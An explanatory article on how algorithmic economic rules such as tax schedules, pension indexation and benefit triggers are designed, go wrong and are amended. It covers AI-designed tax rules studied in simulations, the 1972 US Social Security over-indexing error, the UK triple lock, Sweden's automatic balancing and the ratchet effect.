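# Override, sunset and amendment mechanisms for algorithmic economic rules

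## What algorithmic economic rules are and how they can be changed

An algorithmic economic rule fixes taxes, payments, quotas or spending limits by formula or code, without a fresh decision each time. In the most familiar case, income tax, a legislature sets the brackets and rates, and each bill follows by arithmetic. With a rate of 10% up to 20,000 and 30% above that, the tax on an income of 50,000 is 2,000 plus 9,000, or 11,000. If the law ties pensions to consumer prices, a 3% rise in prices increases a pension of 1,000 a month to 1,030. A fishery rule might allow boats to take 20% of the estimated stock, so a survey that finds 100,000 tonnes gives a catch limit of 20,000 tonnes.

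Different people usually design, adopt and run an algorithmic economic rule. For a pension, actuaries work out the formula, parliament enacts it, and an agency's software applies it each month. The agency usually sees the odd cases first, and the actuaries are best placed to explain them, but only parliament can change the law.

An AI system could fill any of these roles except, so far, the adopter's. A rule is AI-designed if an AI system chose its form or parameters, regardless of who adopted it. An agency that uses a model to process claims under a formula that parliament wrote has automated the rule's operation, not its design.

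### Faults, corrections and the default outcome

A design error is present from the day a rule is adopted. The US Congress made one in 1972, when it enacted a Social Security formula that compensated future pensioners for inflation twice. Drift occurs later, when the world changes and an unchanged rule no longer fits it. If wages rise and tax thresholds do not, for example, higher rates reach people the legislature did not intend them for. Gaming occurs when people change their behaviour to exploit a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. A catch limit that counts only landed fish, for instance, encourages crews to throw small fish overboard and fill the quota with more valuable ones.

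These faults can have similar effects. Any of them could push pension spending above forecast, for example, but each calls for a different response. A design error requires a decision about every payment made since the rule began. Drift may need only a new threshold from next year. A fix for gaming needs monitoring, because people will adapt to the new version too.

Correcting a rule involves detecting the fault, deciding what to do, changing the rule, and repairing the harm it has already done. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. After Australia stopped Robodebt, a scheme that raised false welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, it still had to find and repay the people who had paid.

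The default outcome is what happens to a rule if nobody acts. The rule may continue, lapse or revert to an earlier version, so the same votes can produce different results depending on the default. Suppose a legislature agrees that a benefit formula is faulty but cannot agree on a replacement. If the default is continuation, the faulty formula stays, and those who gain from it only need to block a replacement. If the formula lapses, payments stop, and the people who rely on them have to assemble a majority to restore them. If it reverts, the old formula returns with whatever faults it had.

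### How an AI system designs a rule

Research on AI design has taken place almost entirely in simulated economies and laboratory games. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the best-known example, uses reinforcement learning at two levels. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. On the lower level, simulated workers move about a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Each learns to raise its own utility, which increases with money after tax and decreases with labour. On the upper level, a planner learns to raise social welfare. It sets the tax rates for seven fixed income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years and returns the revenue in equal shares. One of the two welfare measures multiplies total income by equality, which runs from 0 when one worker holds everything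 to 1 when all hold the same.

Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable. Each new set of tax rates changes which actions benefit the workers, and their responses mislead the planner until they have adapted. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained them in stages. The workers practised first without taxes and then under random ones, before the planner began to optimise. When the planner began too early, it failed to improve.

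Their yardstick was a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best marginal tax rate at income $z$:

$$T'(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e}$$

Here $G(z)$ is the weight society gives to extra income for people above $z$, and $a(z)$ describes how quickly incomes thin out above $z$. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which income grows when the share people keep of an extra coin grows by 1%. In a one-step economy of 100 workers, where the formula's assumptions hold, the planner arrived at nearly the same schedule as Saez. In the trading economy with four workers, the planner scored 8% higher than the Saez schedule on a utilitarian measure and 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the margins were 2% and 8.6%.

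A standard regression on the four-worker economy put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula performed best with a value of about 3. If $G$ is 0.25 and $a$ is 1.5, for example, the first value gives a tax rate of 36% and the second gives 14%. Saez's derivation treats people's responses as independent, and in this economy they were not. A higher rate in the second-highest bracket led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, which cut the incomes of low-skilled gatherers who earned far less than that bracket's threshold.

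High earners in the simulation also learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between years. The learned schedule put its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the brackets either side. A simplified schedule of that shape might charge 10% up to 40 coins, 60% from 40 to 160 and 10% above. Under it, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 152 in all, while one who earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 92. Workers did not shift income this way under US federal rates, which only rise with income, so that concentrating income in one year never saves tax. The planner still collected the most revenue, because it had trained against workers who gamed the schedule. It had not trained against workers who hide income, since the simulation made that impossible. Zheng and colleagues do not consider the results ready for real-world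 policy.

Someone still had to define welfare for that planner, whereas *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) took its objective from human votes. In the paper's game, four players receive coins, usually in unequal amounts, and decide each round how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. The researchers recorded people playing, trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted, and used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New human players then played under both this rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they preferred.

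The winning rule paid players broadly by the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 62% against trained human referees, and 61% against a rule that returned each player's own contribution with its growth. Against a rule that paid players by the fraction they contributed, it won 54.5%, but it had no lead where starting wealth was most unequal.

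In a second version of the experiment, the team trained another rule on simulated players who were perfectly self-interested. With unequal endowments, that rule paid mostly the three poorer players. Among real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off. This is a design error in the strict sense, and it did not show up in the simulation that produced the rule.

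*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) applies the approach to a shared resource that can run out, much like a fishery. The learned planner allocated generously when the resource was plentiful and temporarily cut allocations to people who gave little back. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the same problem in networks where each participant has a local pool.

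In two simulations from 2025, language models read a description of the economy and replied with tax rates or hours of work. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as both the planner and 100 workers with personas drawn from US census data. With the seven US brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over actual US rates, while a Saez-style schedule, found by searching around the planner's own, raised it by 114%. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the planner improved on Saez. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months. Its planner did no better than Saez or US rates for the first 40 months but later beat both on equality times productivity, though Saez rates kept inflation lower.

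Relying on any of these rankings would be unwise. Abolishing taxes always gave the highest productivity in the economies of Zheng and colleagues, but the lowest in the economy of Wang and colleagues, who measure productivity as average wealth. A tax schedule tuned to one model could be a design error in the other, and nobody has shown which model is closer to a real country.

### How far practice has gone

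Governments have started by using AI to draft rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026, in *Government by AI?*, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter estimated Gemini's share of the work at 80% to 90%, though one employee recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the actual regulatory text. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which had not yet been published.

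Other agencies are also using AI in rulemaking or proposing to. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) lists a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, and a proposal from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to analyse public comments, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a news report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Firms also sell drafting software to legislatures, and Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* found no regulation that limits its use.

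If officials choose the figure in a rule and a model writes the surrounding text, the officials have still designed the rule. The distinction between drafting and design is less clear in an extreme case that lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact describe in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In that case, a model picks the subject, decides what to do, writes the justification and rebuts the public's comments, with little human review.

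A brief search in late 2026 found no tax schedule, benefit formula or quota in force whose parameters an AI system had chosen. The nearest case is a city ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, which exempts residents from paying for a new water meter when someone steals the old one. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that councillor Ramiro Rosário gave ChatGPT a 289-character instruction and received a bill that included suggestions of its own. The 36-member council passed it unanimously, and it took effect on 23 November 2023, according to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*. The ordinance settles a charge in advance for everyone in the same position, so it counts as a very simple algorithmic economic rule. But Rosário chose its aim, and it contains no formula that anyone optimised. The Independent reported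 that his colleagues did not know ChatGPT had written the bill when they voted, and that he revealed this only once the law was in force. Other cases may well have gone unnoticed.

### What may differ when an AI designs the rule

Nearly all experience with correcting economic rules comes from rules that people designed. People leave memoranda, committee reports and rejected drafts, which a later reviewer can use to tell a mistake from an unpopular choice. With a trained planner, the reviewer has a set of rates and an exact objective, often more exact than anything in a legislative record, but no explanation of how the objective led to the rates. Zheng and colleagues concede that their schedules cannot be explained intuitively.

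This is also a legal weakness in the United States. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, points out that courts can strike down regulations as arbitrary and that agencies must disclose the studies, data and computer models behind them. An agency that rents its model from a contractor is unlikely to know fully how the contractor trained it. Another post in Notice & Comment raises this problem with SweetREX, a federal tool built mainly on Gemini.

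Designers can reduce the problem if they accept trade-offs. Koster and Balaguer deliberately left their system without memory, so that its rule depends only on what the richer and poorer players contribute relative to their means, and a person can put it into words. Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts behind any draft, since a leading question can produce a confident case for almost anything. Karten and colleagues count it as an advantage of language models that they give reasons in plain text. But their planner's prompts carry forward whichever schedule has scored best so far, so the reasons given for a schedule may have little to do with why it scored well. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept a rule when they can see who wrote it, follow the reasons and have the decision reviewed, with remedies that can change the rule as well as the individual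 outcome, and that accuracy would not be enough.

Redesign also becomes faster, but mostly in one of the four steps. A model can produce a replacement text in minutes, while people still have to detect the fault and decide what to do about it. Ascher argues that their capacity to review should set the pace, and would bar agencies from using output that takes as long to check as the work would have taken to do. Skerry thinks this describes most rulemaking, because a proper check has to look for what the model left out as well as what it got wrong. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, so Skerry's estimate is not neutral, but the point about omissions is hard to rebut. A tax schedule is easier to test than a legal text, since anyone with the simulator can run it again. However, a rerun uses the same assumptions, which may be the source of the fault.

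Rules that are easy to redesign invite frequent revision, and there is some evidence about its effects. Wang and colleagues credit their planner's success partly to its freedom to keep adjusting rates. Karten and colleagues varied how long workers lived under one tax schedule before the planner changed it. The economy reached 62% of the best attainable welfare with 8 steps between changes, 85% with 64 and 90% with 128. Doubling the interval again brought no further gain. The planner had at least about 30 revisions in each run with intervals of up to 128 steps, so a lack of revisions does not explain the poor results at short intervals. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle into new hours, and at the shorter intervals the rates changed again before they had. Some real household responses to a tax, such as changing jobs or moving house, take years. A government that redesigned its schedule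 every month would be judging each version by reactions to earlier ones.

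## Indexation formulas and automatic triggers

A government can keep a rule up to date by writing adjustments into it, so that no new vote is needed each time conditions change. Indexation adjusts the rule in small steps, as when pensions rise each year with prices. A trigger switches a provision on or off when some measure crosses a threshold, as when high unemployment entitles people to extra weeks of benefit. But if the adjustment is faulty, the error also grows automatically, as it did with the US pension formula of 1972.

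### The double-indexing error

Before 1972, Congress raised Social Security pensions by passing a law each time. Actuaries estimated the programme's finances on the assumption that wages and prices would stay constant. When wages rose, tax revenue exceeded the forecast, and Congress spent the surplus on higher pensions. Between 1940 and 1974, pensions rose by 391% and prices by 252%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* (2024).

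Automatic increases needed a different forecasting method, because Congress had to set tax rates for them in advance. In 1971 an official advisory council recommended forecasts in which wages and prices both rose. The switch gave Social Security a large projected surplus, according to the Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund Part II* (2023). On 28 June 1972 Senator Frank Church proposed spending the surplus on a 20% pension increase, followed by automatic increases, in an amendment to a bill on the government's debt limit. Congress passed the bill two days later, and President Nixon signed it on 1 July, the last possible day. No legislative committee had examined the 20% increase or the new forecasting method, according to *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*, a history by former committee staff members Kelley and Humphreys.

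The law set a pension by applying a series of percentages to a worker's average monthly wage. In September 1972 these were 108% of the first $110, 39% of the next $290, and mostly smaller shares above that, down to 20%. When prices rose, every percentage rose in proportion. An 11% increase that Congress passed for 1974 and three later automatic increases raised the first percentage to 146% by June 1977.

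The formula worked as intended for people who had already retired. Their average wage no longer changed, so their pension rose once with prices. For people still working, wages were also rising, partly because of inflation. When they retired, the formula applied higher percentages to higher wages and so compensated them for inflation twice.

A simplified case shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose the pension is a single percentage of the final wage, starting at 40%. Wages rise 5% a year, and the percentage rises 3% a year with prices. After ten years a monthly wage of $1,000 has become $1,629, and the percentage has become

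$$40\% \times 1.03^{10} \approx 54\%$$

The pension is therefore about $876, although $652 would have been enough to keep pace with wages. With 8% inflation, the replacement rate reaches about 86% after ten years. Wage growth does not affect the replacement rate in this example, because it raises the pension and the wage in the same proportion.

### Why the error stayed hidden

Two features of the real formula slowed this down. One was that the law used a plain average of past wages, which trails the final wage when wages are rising. If wages grow 5% a year, a 19-year average is 67% of the final year's wage, and a 35-year average is 49%. For men retiring in 1975, the law averaged wages over 19 years, and it was lengthening the period to 35.

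The other was the benefit formula's brackets, which paid lower percentages on higher portions of a worker's average wage. Their dollar thresholds did not rise with wages, so wage growth pushed more of each worker's average into the brackets that paid less. Under the percentages of June 1975, a worker with an average wage of $500 a month received a pension of $323, or 65% of the average, while a worker with an average of $1,000 received about $485, or 49%.

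Wage growth therefore pulled the replacement rate down while inflation pushed it up. *Social Security* (Myers 1993), a textbook by the programme's former chief actuary, estimates that the two effects cancel out when wages rise about 1.9 times as fast as prices, for example 3.75% against 2%. Wage and price growth in the 1950s and 1960s happened to be close to that ratio. Congress had been raising the percentages in the same way through legislation, and the results had looked reasonable for two decades. The official forecast in 1972 assumed wage growth of 5% and inflation of 2.75%, a ratio of 1.8, so it also showed roughly steady replacement rates.

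Older forecasts could not have revealed the problem either. McKay (1982), an actuary at the Social Security Administration, points out that until 1970, projections of average benefits left out wage growth and inflation.

The error appeared once somebody varied inflation and held real wage growth constant. The Panel on Social Security Financing (1975), a group of economists and actuaries that the Senate commissioned, published the results of such a test. With real wages growing by about 2% a year throughout, a single worker retiring at 65 in 2050 would have had these replacement rates:

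| Earnings | 2% inflation | 3% inflation | 4% inflation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 65% | 86% | 109% |
| Median | 42% | 52% | 63% |
| Maximum taxable | 32% | 38% | 44% |

At 4% inflation, the low earner would have received more in retirement than at work. The panel called the formula "over-indexed". Myers rejects the similar label "double-indexing" because the brackets and the averaging could cancel or outweigh the second adjustment. He estimates that with wages rising 5% and prices 2%, replacement rates would have fallen by about 30% over 75 years. The fault was about as serious under either description, because pensions depended on the ratio between wage growth and inflation, which Congress did not control and nobody could forecast.

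An AI planner could make the same mistake. If it trained only in simulated economies where wages rose 5% and prices 2.75%, the 1972 formula would look stable, and the planner would have no reason to avoid it, however many alternatives it searched. Simulations that vary inflation separately from real wages would help reveal the problem, and an agency could easily run them for any formula, whether a person or an AI designed it.

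### What officials knew

Andrew Biggs (2026) argues in *It's Fine to Embrace FDR's Vision of Social Security* that the Social Security Administration knew of the risk and failed to explain it to Congress. His earliest evidence is an analysis by its actuaries from September 1970. When they raised assumed inflation from 2% to 3% and kept real wage growth the same, the projected average cost of benefits between 1975 and 2040 rose by 21%, and the programme became insolvent. Biggs also cites testimony from 1971 in which Myers, who had resigned as chief actuary the year before, warned that the finances would be extremely sensitive to the assumptions. The discussion that followed did not cover why. In January 1973 the agency published a technical note on how strongly replacement rates reacted to small changes in inflation and wage growth.

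The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Notes*, a dated list of such papers, confirms the month of the note. Biggs says the note followed within three months of the amendments, but counts from the second set, in October 1972. Kelley and Humphreys show that automatic increases had become law on 1 July, six months before the note. The note proves that the agency understood the problem two years before the first automatic increase, when a correction would have been cheap, but not what anyone knew when Congress voted for automatic increases.

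The 1970 analysis is better evidence on that point. It showed that costs were sensitive to inflation, though it did not spell out what would happen to replacement rates. Other experts were uneasy at the time. In *Amendments to Social Security*, published in an actuaries' newsletter, Trowbridge (1972) called the financing method a "substantial departure from the past". Myers published "Social Security's Hidden Hazards" in the *Wall Street Journal* four weeks after the law passed.

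Kelley and Humphreys give a more innocent account, in which the alarm began with unexpected inflation and a bad forecast in 1974. Both sides have an interest in the question, since Kelley and Humphreys had worked for the committees that handled the law and Biggs wants smaller pensions for people who can save for themselves. Biggs's claim about motive is the weakest part of his case. It relies on Myers's opinion that senior officials wanted a much larger programme and knew that Congress would find it hard to cut back. Biggs's own best guess is that Congress did not understand what it was passing. The record contains evidence of a failure to warn, but it does not show that anyone planned the error.

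### The repair

Inflation reached 6.2% in 1973 and about 11% in 1974. In May 1974 Social Security's Trustees projected a 75-year deficit of 2.98% of taxable payroll, so closing it would have required raising the payroll tax by about three percentage points. A year earlier they had projected a deficit of 0.32% according to Myers, or 0.51% according to the Congressional Research Service. The Trustees attributed the increase mainly to new population projections.

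This explanation accounted for only half of the deficit. The Panel on Social Security Financing put the deficit at 6% and attributed half of it to the falling ratio of workers to pensioners and half to the formula. The demographic change was the more familiar cause and had drawn attention away from the error in the formula's design. The two causes needed different remedies, since even a large tax increase would have left pensions dependent on the inflation rate.

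Everyone who studied the formula agreed that Congress should calculate new pensions separately from adjusting old ones, but they disagreed about what should replace the formula. In March 1975 an advisory council recommended wage indexing, which converts each year's past wages to current wage levels. If average wages have doubled since a worker earned $400 a month, that month counts as $800. The bracket thresholds also rise with average wages, while the percentages stay fixed. If everyone's wages double, new pensions double, and the replacement rate stays the same whatever happens to prices.

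The Consultant Panel on Social Security (1976) preferred to index past wages and thresholds to prices. New pensions would still have gained purchasing power, but they would have fallen as a share of earnings whenever wages outpaced prices. This would have cost much less than wage indexing and left Congress to decide on any further increases. Supporters of wage indexing replied that Congress would certainly vote for those increases, so the savings would not materialize. The choice was partly about whether pensions should keep up with wages if Congress did nothing.

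President Ford's administration sent Congress a wage-indexing bill in June 1976, too late to pass before the election. President Carter sent another in 1977, when the estimated deficit had reached 8.2% of payroll, and signed the final law on 20 December. It took effect in January 1979. Carter signed it five and a half years after Congress enacted the original formula and three and a half years after the Trustees' report, although the main solution had been available since March 1975.

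The new formula paid 90% of the lowest band of indexed earnings, 32% of the middle band and 15% of the top band. Snee and Ross report in *Social Security Amendments of 1977* that it removed more than half of the long-range deficit. Higher payroll taxes covered much of the rest, so workers and employers shared the cost with future pensioners.

The repair left pensions higher relative to earnings than they had been in 1970. For an average earner retiring at 65, the replacement rate rose from 34% in 1970 to 42% in 1974, according to an account of the dispute published by the Social Security Administration. Congress had voted for those increases itself, and the first automatic increase came in June 1975. Forecasters expected the rate to reach 46% by 1979, 60% by 2020 and 67% by 2050 without the repair. The new law aimed for 42%. Biggs, who compares pensions with career earnings adjusted for wage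 growth, puts the rate for a medium earner at 29% in 1969, 52% or 54% in 1981 (he gives both) and about 42% in 1985. The peak came after the repair because people who turned 65 in 1981 were born in 1916 and still had the old formula.

### The notch

Congress left everyone born before 1917 on the old formula, which overreacted to inflation, and those still working could keep adding recent, inflated wages to it. People born later had to use the new formula, except that those born from 1917 to 1921 could choose a transitional version. That version ignored wages earned after age 61 and gave no inflation increases between 1978 and the year they turned 62.

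The result was a sharp drop in benefits, soon known as the notch. Myers compares two people who had always earned the taxable maximum and claimed pensions in early 1982. One had turned 65 at the end of 1981 and received $789 a month. The other turned 65 a few weeks later and received $679. If the transitional formula had counted wages from ages 62 to 64, the second pension would have been $782.

Kelley and Humphreys estimate how much average earners retiring at 65 lost when the formula changed. On the forecasts available in 1977, the loss was 10% for people born in 1917 and 14% for those born in 1920. The Trustees expected pension increases to fall to 5% a year by 1982, but the increases averaged 9.9% over five years, and the losses came to 13% and 29%. The gap grew mainly because inflation kept raising benefits under the old formula, so the comparison exaggerates how badly the younger group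 fared. Most of that group received about what Congress intended, measured against the target of 42%.

Congress could have avoided the notch. Ford's bill barred everyone from using wages earned after 1978 in the old formula. The Carter administration dropped this restriction, apparently while closing a loophole that would have given some existing pensioners a windfall. Myers described the unequal treatment in an appendix to his 1977 testimony, but there is no sign that anyone followed it up. In 1979 he proposed counting the older group's new wages under the new rules, which would have saved $34 billion over five years. The Social Security Administration opposed any change, and the largest pensioners' organisation opposed a cut.

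People born just after the cut-off campaigned for compensation for more than a decade. The Senior Citizens League's *Notch Report* argues that the change was "unduly harsh" on people who had planned their retirement around the 1972 law. A commission appointed by Congress rejected their claim in 1994. By then, it was no longer realistic to take the excess back from the older group, and extending it to the younger one would have repeated the original error at public expense. A transition rule needs the same tests as the formula it introduces, including a comparison of people on either side of the cut-off under high inflation.

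### The UK triple lock

British governments have promised since 2010 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, price inflation and 2.5%. A flaw of this "triple lock" is that volatility alone can make the pension grow faster than both earnings and prices over several years. If prices rise 5% and earnings 2% in one year, and the figures are reversed the next, prices and earnings each rise 7.1% over the two years, but the pension rises 10.25%.

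The pandemic produced an extreme case of the triple lock raising pensions faster than earnings. Average earnings fell by 1% in the year to mid-2020, as millions of workers went on reduced pay, but pensions still rose by the 2.5% minimum in April 2021. Earnings then rebounded by 8.3%. Over the two years, earnings grew by about 7%, but the triple lock would have raised pensions by 11%.

This fault was easy to see because the next increase depended directly on a widely reported statistic. Ministers announced in September 2021 that they would suspend the earnings part of the lock for 2022–23. They needed legislation because the earnings link is statutory, although the full triple lock is only a policy. Parliament passed it in November, five months before the increase was due.

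The state pension rose by 3.1% in April 2022, based on inflation the previous September, but by April prices were rising at 9% a year. The full new state pension went up from £179.60 a week to £185.15, whereas the original rule would have raised it to about £194.50. The lock returned in 2023 with an increase of 10.1%, which made up for the delay in matching prices but not for the missing earnings growth. Because each increase builds on the last, the one-year suspension permanently lowered the pension by almost 5% compared with the original rule.

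The triple lock's long-term cost is still a problem. In July 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, put it at £15.5 billion a year by 2029–30, about three times the original estimate. Basing increases on earnings averaged over several years would remove most of the effect of volatility, but it would also end the promise that pensions rise at least as fast as earnings and prices every year.

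### Sweden's automatic balancing

Sweden tried to make its pension system correct its own finances. Workers' contributions pay for current pensions, and each worker has an account that records a claim on future ones. Accounts and pensions normally follow average income. Since 2001 the law has also required a yearly calculation:

$$\text{balance ratio} = \frac{\text{value of future contributions} + \text{buffer funds}}{\text{pension liabilities}}$$

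If the ratio falls below 1, the increase in accounts and pensions shrinks by the same proportion. No minister or legislator has to approve the cut. Once the finances recover, faster increases make up for the reduction.

The financial crisis activated the mechanism for the first time. At the end of 2008, future contributions were worth 6,477 billion kronor, the buffer funds 707 billion and liabilities 7,428 billion, so the ratio of assets to liabilities was 0.967. Pensions would have fallen by about 4.5% in 2010. Much of the shortfall arose because the funds were valued at share prices on 31 December 2008, after losing about a fifth of their value in a year.

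In 2009, before any cut had taken effect, parliament changed the calculation to use the funds' three-year average value. That average was 821 billion, which raised the ratio to 0.983 and reduced the cut to 3%. The amendment mostly spread the loss over time. Pensions fell by a further 4.3% in 2011, and the low 2008 value stayed in the average for two more years. The government also cut pensioners' income tax, which moved part of the cost to taxpayers. Workers also bore part of it because their accounts grew more slowly.

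It is hard to say whether this amendment mainly repaired the formula or mainly avoided an unpopular result. Valuing a long-term fund on a single day is a poor method in any year, and the designers could have tested it against earlier stock market crashes. But parliament found the defect only when the formula was about to cut pensions, a year before an election. Nobody had objected when the same method counted high share prices in full. Since 2017 a further amendment has applied only a third of any shortfall, so a ratio of 0.97 is now treated as 0.99. This makes pensions steadier, but a lasting deficit takes longer to close.

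Unlike many automatic cuts, those made by Sweden's pension balancing mechanism took effect. Congress, by contrast, postponed the cuts required by Medicare's physician payment formula year after year. The Swedish agency in charge also published the full calculation every year, which made a fault in the mechanism visible early enough to correct.

### Unemployment triggers that switch off too soon

Automatic stabilizers are taxes and benefits that support incomes in a recession without a new decision. Income tax bills fall when earnings do, and spending on unemployment benefits rises with the number of claimants. These stabilizers act faster than a stimulus law and need no forecast. Some also have triggers, and the US Extended Benefits programme shows how hard it is to decide when support should stop.

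American states typically pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits, which Congress created in 1970, adds 13 or sometimes 20 weeks when unemployment is high. The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by the scheme who are claiming regular benefits. This rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 120% of its level in the same period of the previous two years. States can also adopt a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 110% of its level in either of the two previous years.

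Both parts of the basic trigger can fail in a long recession. People who use up their regular benefits drop out of the insured rate while still unemployed, so the measure improves as long-term unemployment gets worse. The comparison with earlier years fails if unemployment rises to 10% and stays there, because the rate eventually equals 100% of its earlier level and the extra benefits stop.

The comparison does little harm in a short recession, so the fault became obvious only when unemployment stayed high after 2008. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, which postponed the problem by a year. California's extended benefits stopped in May 2012, when more than 10% of its workforce was unemployed. The people who had been out of work longest lost weeks of benefits that they could not recover later, whereas Swedish pensioners could recover lost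 increases.

The test directs extra support to places where conditions have worsened and keeps a state with permanently high unemployment from paying extended benefits indefinitely. Dropping the test would turn an emergency measure into a longer standard benefit, which Congress may not want.

A change in the unemployment rate is more useful for starting support than for ending it. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This rule would have identified past US recessions early. Its threshold was also crossed in the summer of 2024, when many new workers were entering the labour market and the economy kept growing. A false start costs money, but a second test can limit the expense by ending payments once unemployment falls below a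 set level. Under a stopping rule of 8%, California would have kept its extended benefits in May 2012. Fiscal escape clauses that depend on economic conditions also need separate tests for starting and stopping.

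## The cost of being able to revise a rule

Congress could repair the 1972 pension formula, and Sweden's parliament could soften its balancing mechanism, because both had kept the power to amend. That power has a drawback even when nobody uses it. People respond to the rule they expect to face later as well as to the one in force, and their precautions against a change can leave everyone worse off.

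The ratchet effect occurs when people hide ability or information because revealing it would bring harsher terms later. It arises when a rule maker lacks commitment, the ability to bind itself not to change a rule later. Factory workers understood the effect long before economists modelled it. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a worker at a large American tyre plant from a 1931 study. Piece workers in one department had raised their earnings to $12 a day, and management cut the rate. The workers learned that the company would pay at most $7 for the job, and took care not to produce more.

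### A two-year example

Suppose a regulator buys one unit of a service in each of two years from a firm whose cost is either 4 or 8. Only the firm knows which. The regulator sets the price, wants the service at either cost, and cannot commit this year to what it will pay next year. A price of 8 guarantees the service and gives a low-cost firm a profit of 4. If the regulator learns that the cost is 4, it will cut next year's price to 4, leaving the firm no profit that year.

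A low-cost firm that keeps quiet earns 4 in each year. Profit next year is worth less than profit now, so we multiply it by a discount factor $d$, say 0.9. The firm will reveal its cost only at a first-year price $p$ that makes up for both profits:

$$p - 4 \ge 4 + 4d, \quad \text{so} \quad p \ge 8 + 4d$$

With $d = 0.9$, the price must be at least 11.6. But a high-cost firm would also accept 11.6, earn 3.6 in the first year, then refuse the price of 4 in the second and leave. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, call this strategy "take the money and run". Since both kinds of firm accept the offer, the regulator learns nothing from it and might as well pay 8 in both years.

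This result depends on the firm's freedom to leave. If a firm that took 11.6 also had to sell at 4 the next year, a high-cost firm would lose 4 that year. That loss is worth 3.6 today, which cancels its gain from the first year. The regulator could then tell high-cost and low-cost firms apart, but it would save no money. Paying 11.6 now and 4 next year costs 15.2 in today's money, the same as paying 8 in both years.

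The result also requires the firm's cost to persist. If the cost changed at random each year, the regulator could learn nothing about next year's cost from this year's. The result also assumes that the regulator must buy the service whether the firm's cost is low or high. If the regulator could go without the service for a year, it could offer a price of 7.6. A low-cost firm would accept, because its profit of 3.6 matches what it could gain by waiting for a price of 8, but a high-cost firm would refuse.

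A less drastic option is to offer contracts for different quantities. Suppose $d$ is 0.5, and the regulator offers 8 for a full unit or 4 for half a unit. A high-cost firm breaks even on either. A low-cost firm earns 4 on the full unit and nothing next year. On the half unit it earns 2 now and 4 next year, which is worth 2 today, so it is also indifferent. If the regulator makes the smaller contract slightly smaller, the low-cost firm takes the full unit and reveals its cost. In general, the smaller contract can cover at most $1 - d$ of a unit. At $d = 0.9$ this is a tenth, so the regulator would have to give up nine-tenths of a year's service from a high-cost firm to find out which kind of firm it faces.

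### How far the result extends

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a planner who pays a firm a bonus for each unit of output and can change the bonus after a year. A productive firm can hide its productivity by making only as much as an unproductive one. Whether it does so depends on the bonus. Suppose that making $y$ units costs a productive firm $y^2/4$ and an unproductive firm $y^2/2$. At a bonus of 1, the productive firm would make 2 units and the unproductive firm 1, and the productive firm would earn 0.25 less that year if it copied the unproductive one. At a bonus of 2, it would earn 1 less.

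If copying costs little compared with next year's gain, the productive firm always hides, and if it costs a lot, the firm always reveals itself. In between, it hides just often enough to keep the planner unsure. When a higher bonus makes copying more expensive, as it does here, the planner should set the first-year bonus at least as high as it would for a single year, and sometimes higher. The planner pays any extra to get information, because it cannot promise to keep the scheme unchanged.

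A model with only two cost levels understates the problem. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) considers a firm whose underlying cost can take any value within a range, and which can reduce its costs through effort that the regulator cannot see. The paper proves that no first-year payment scheme makes every type of firm reveal its underlying cost.

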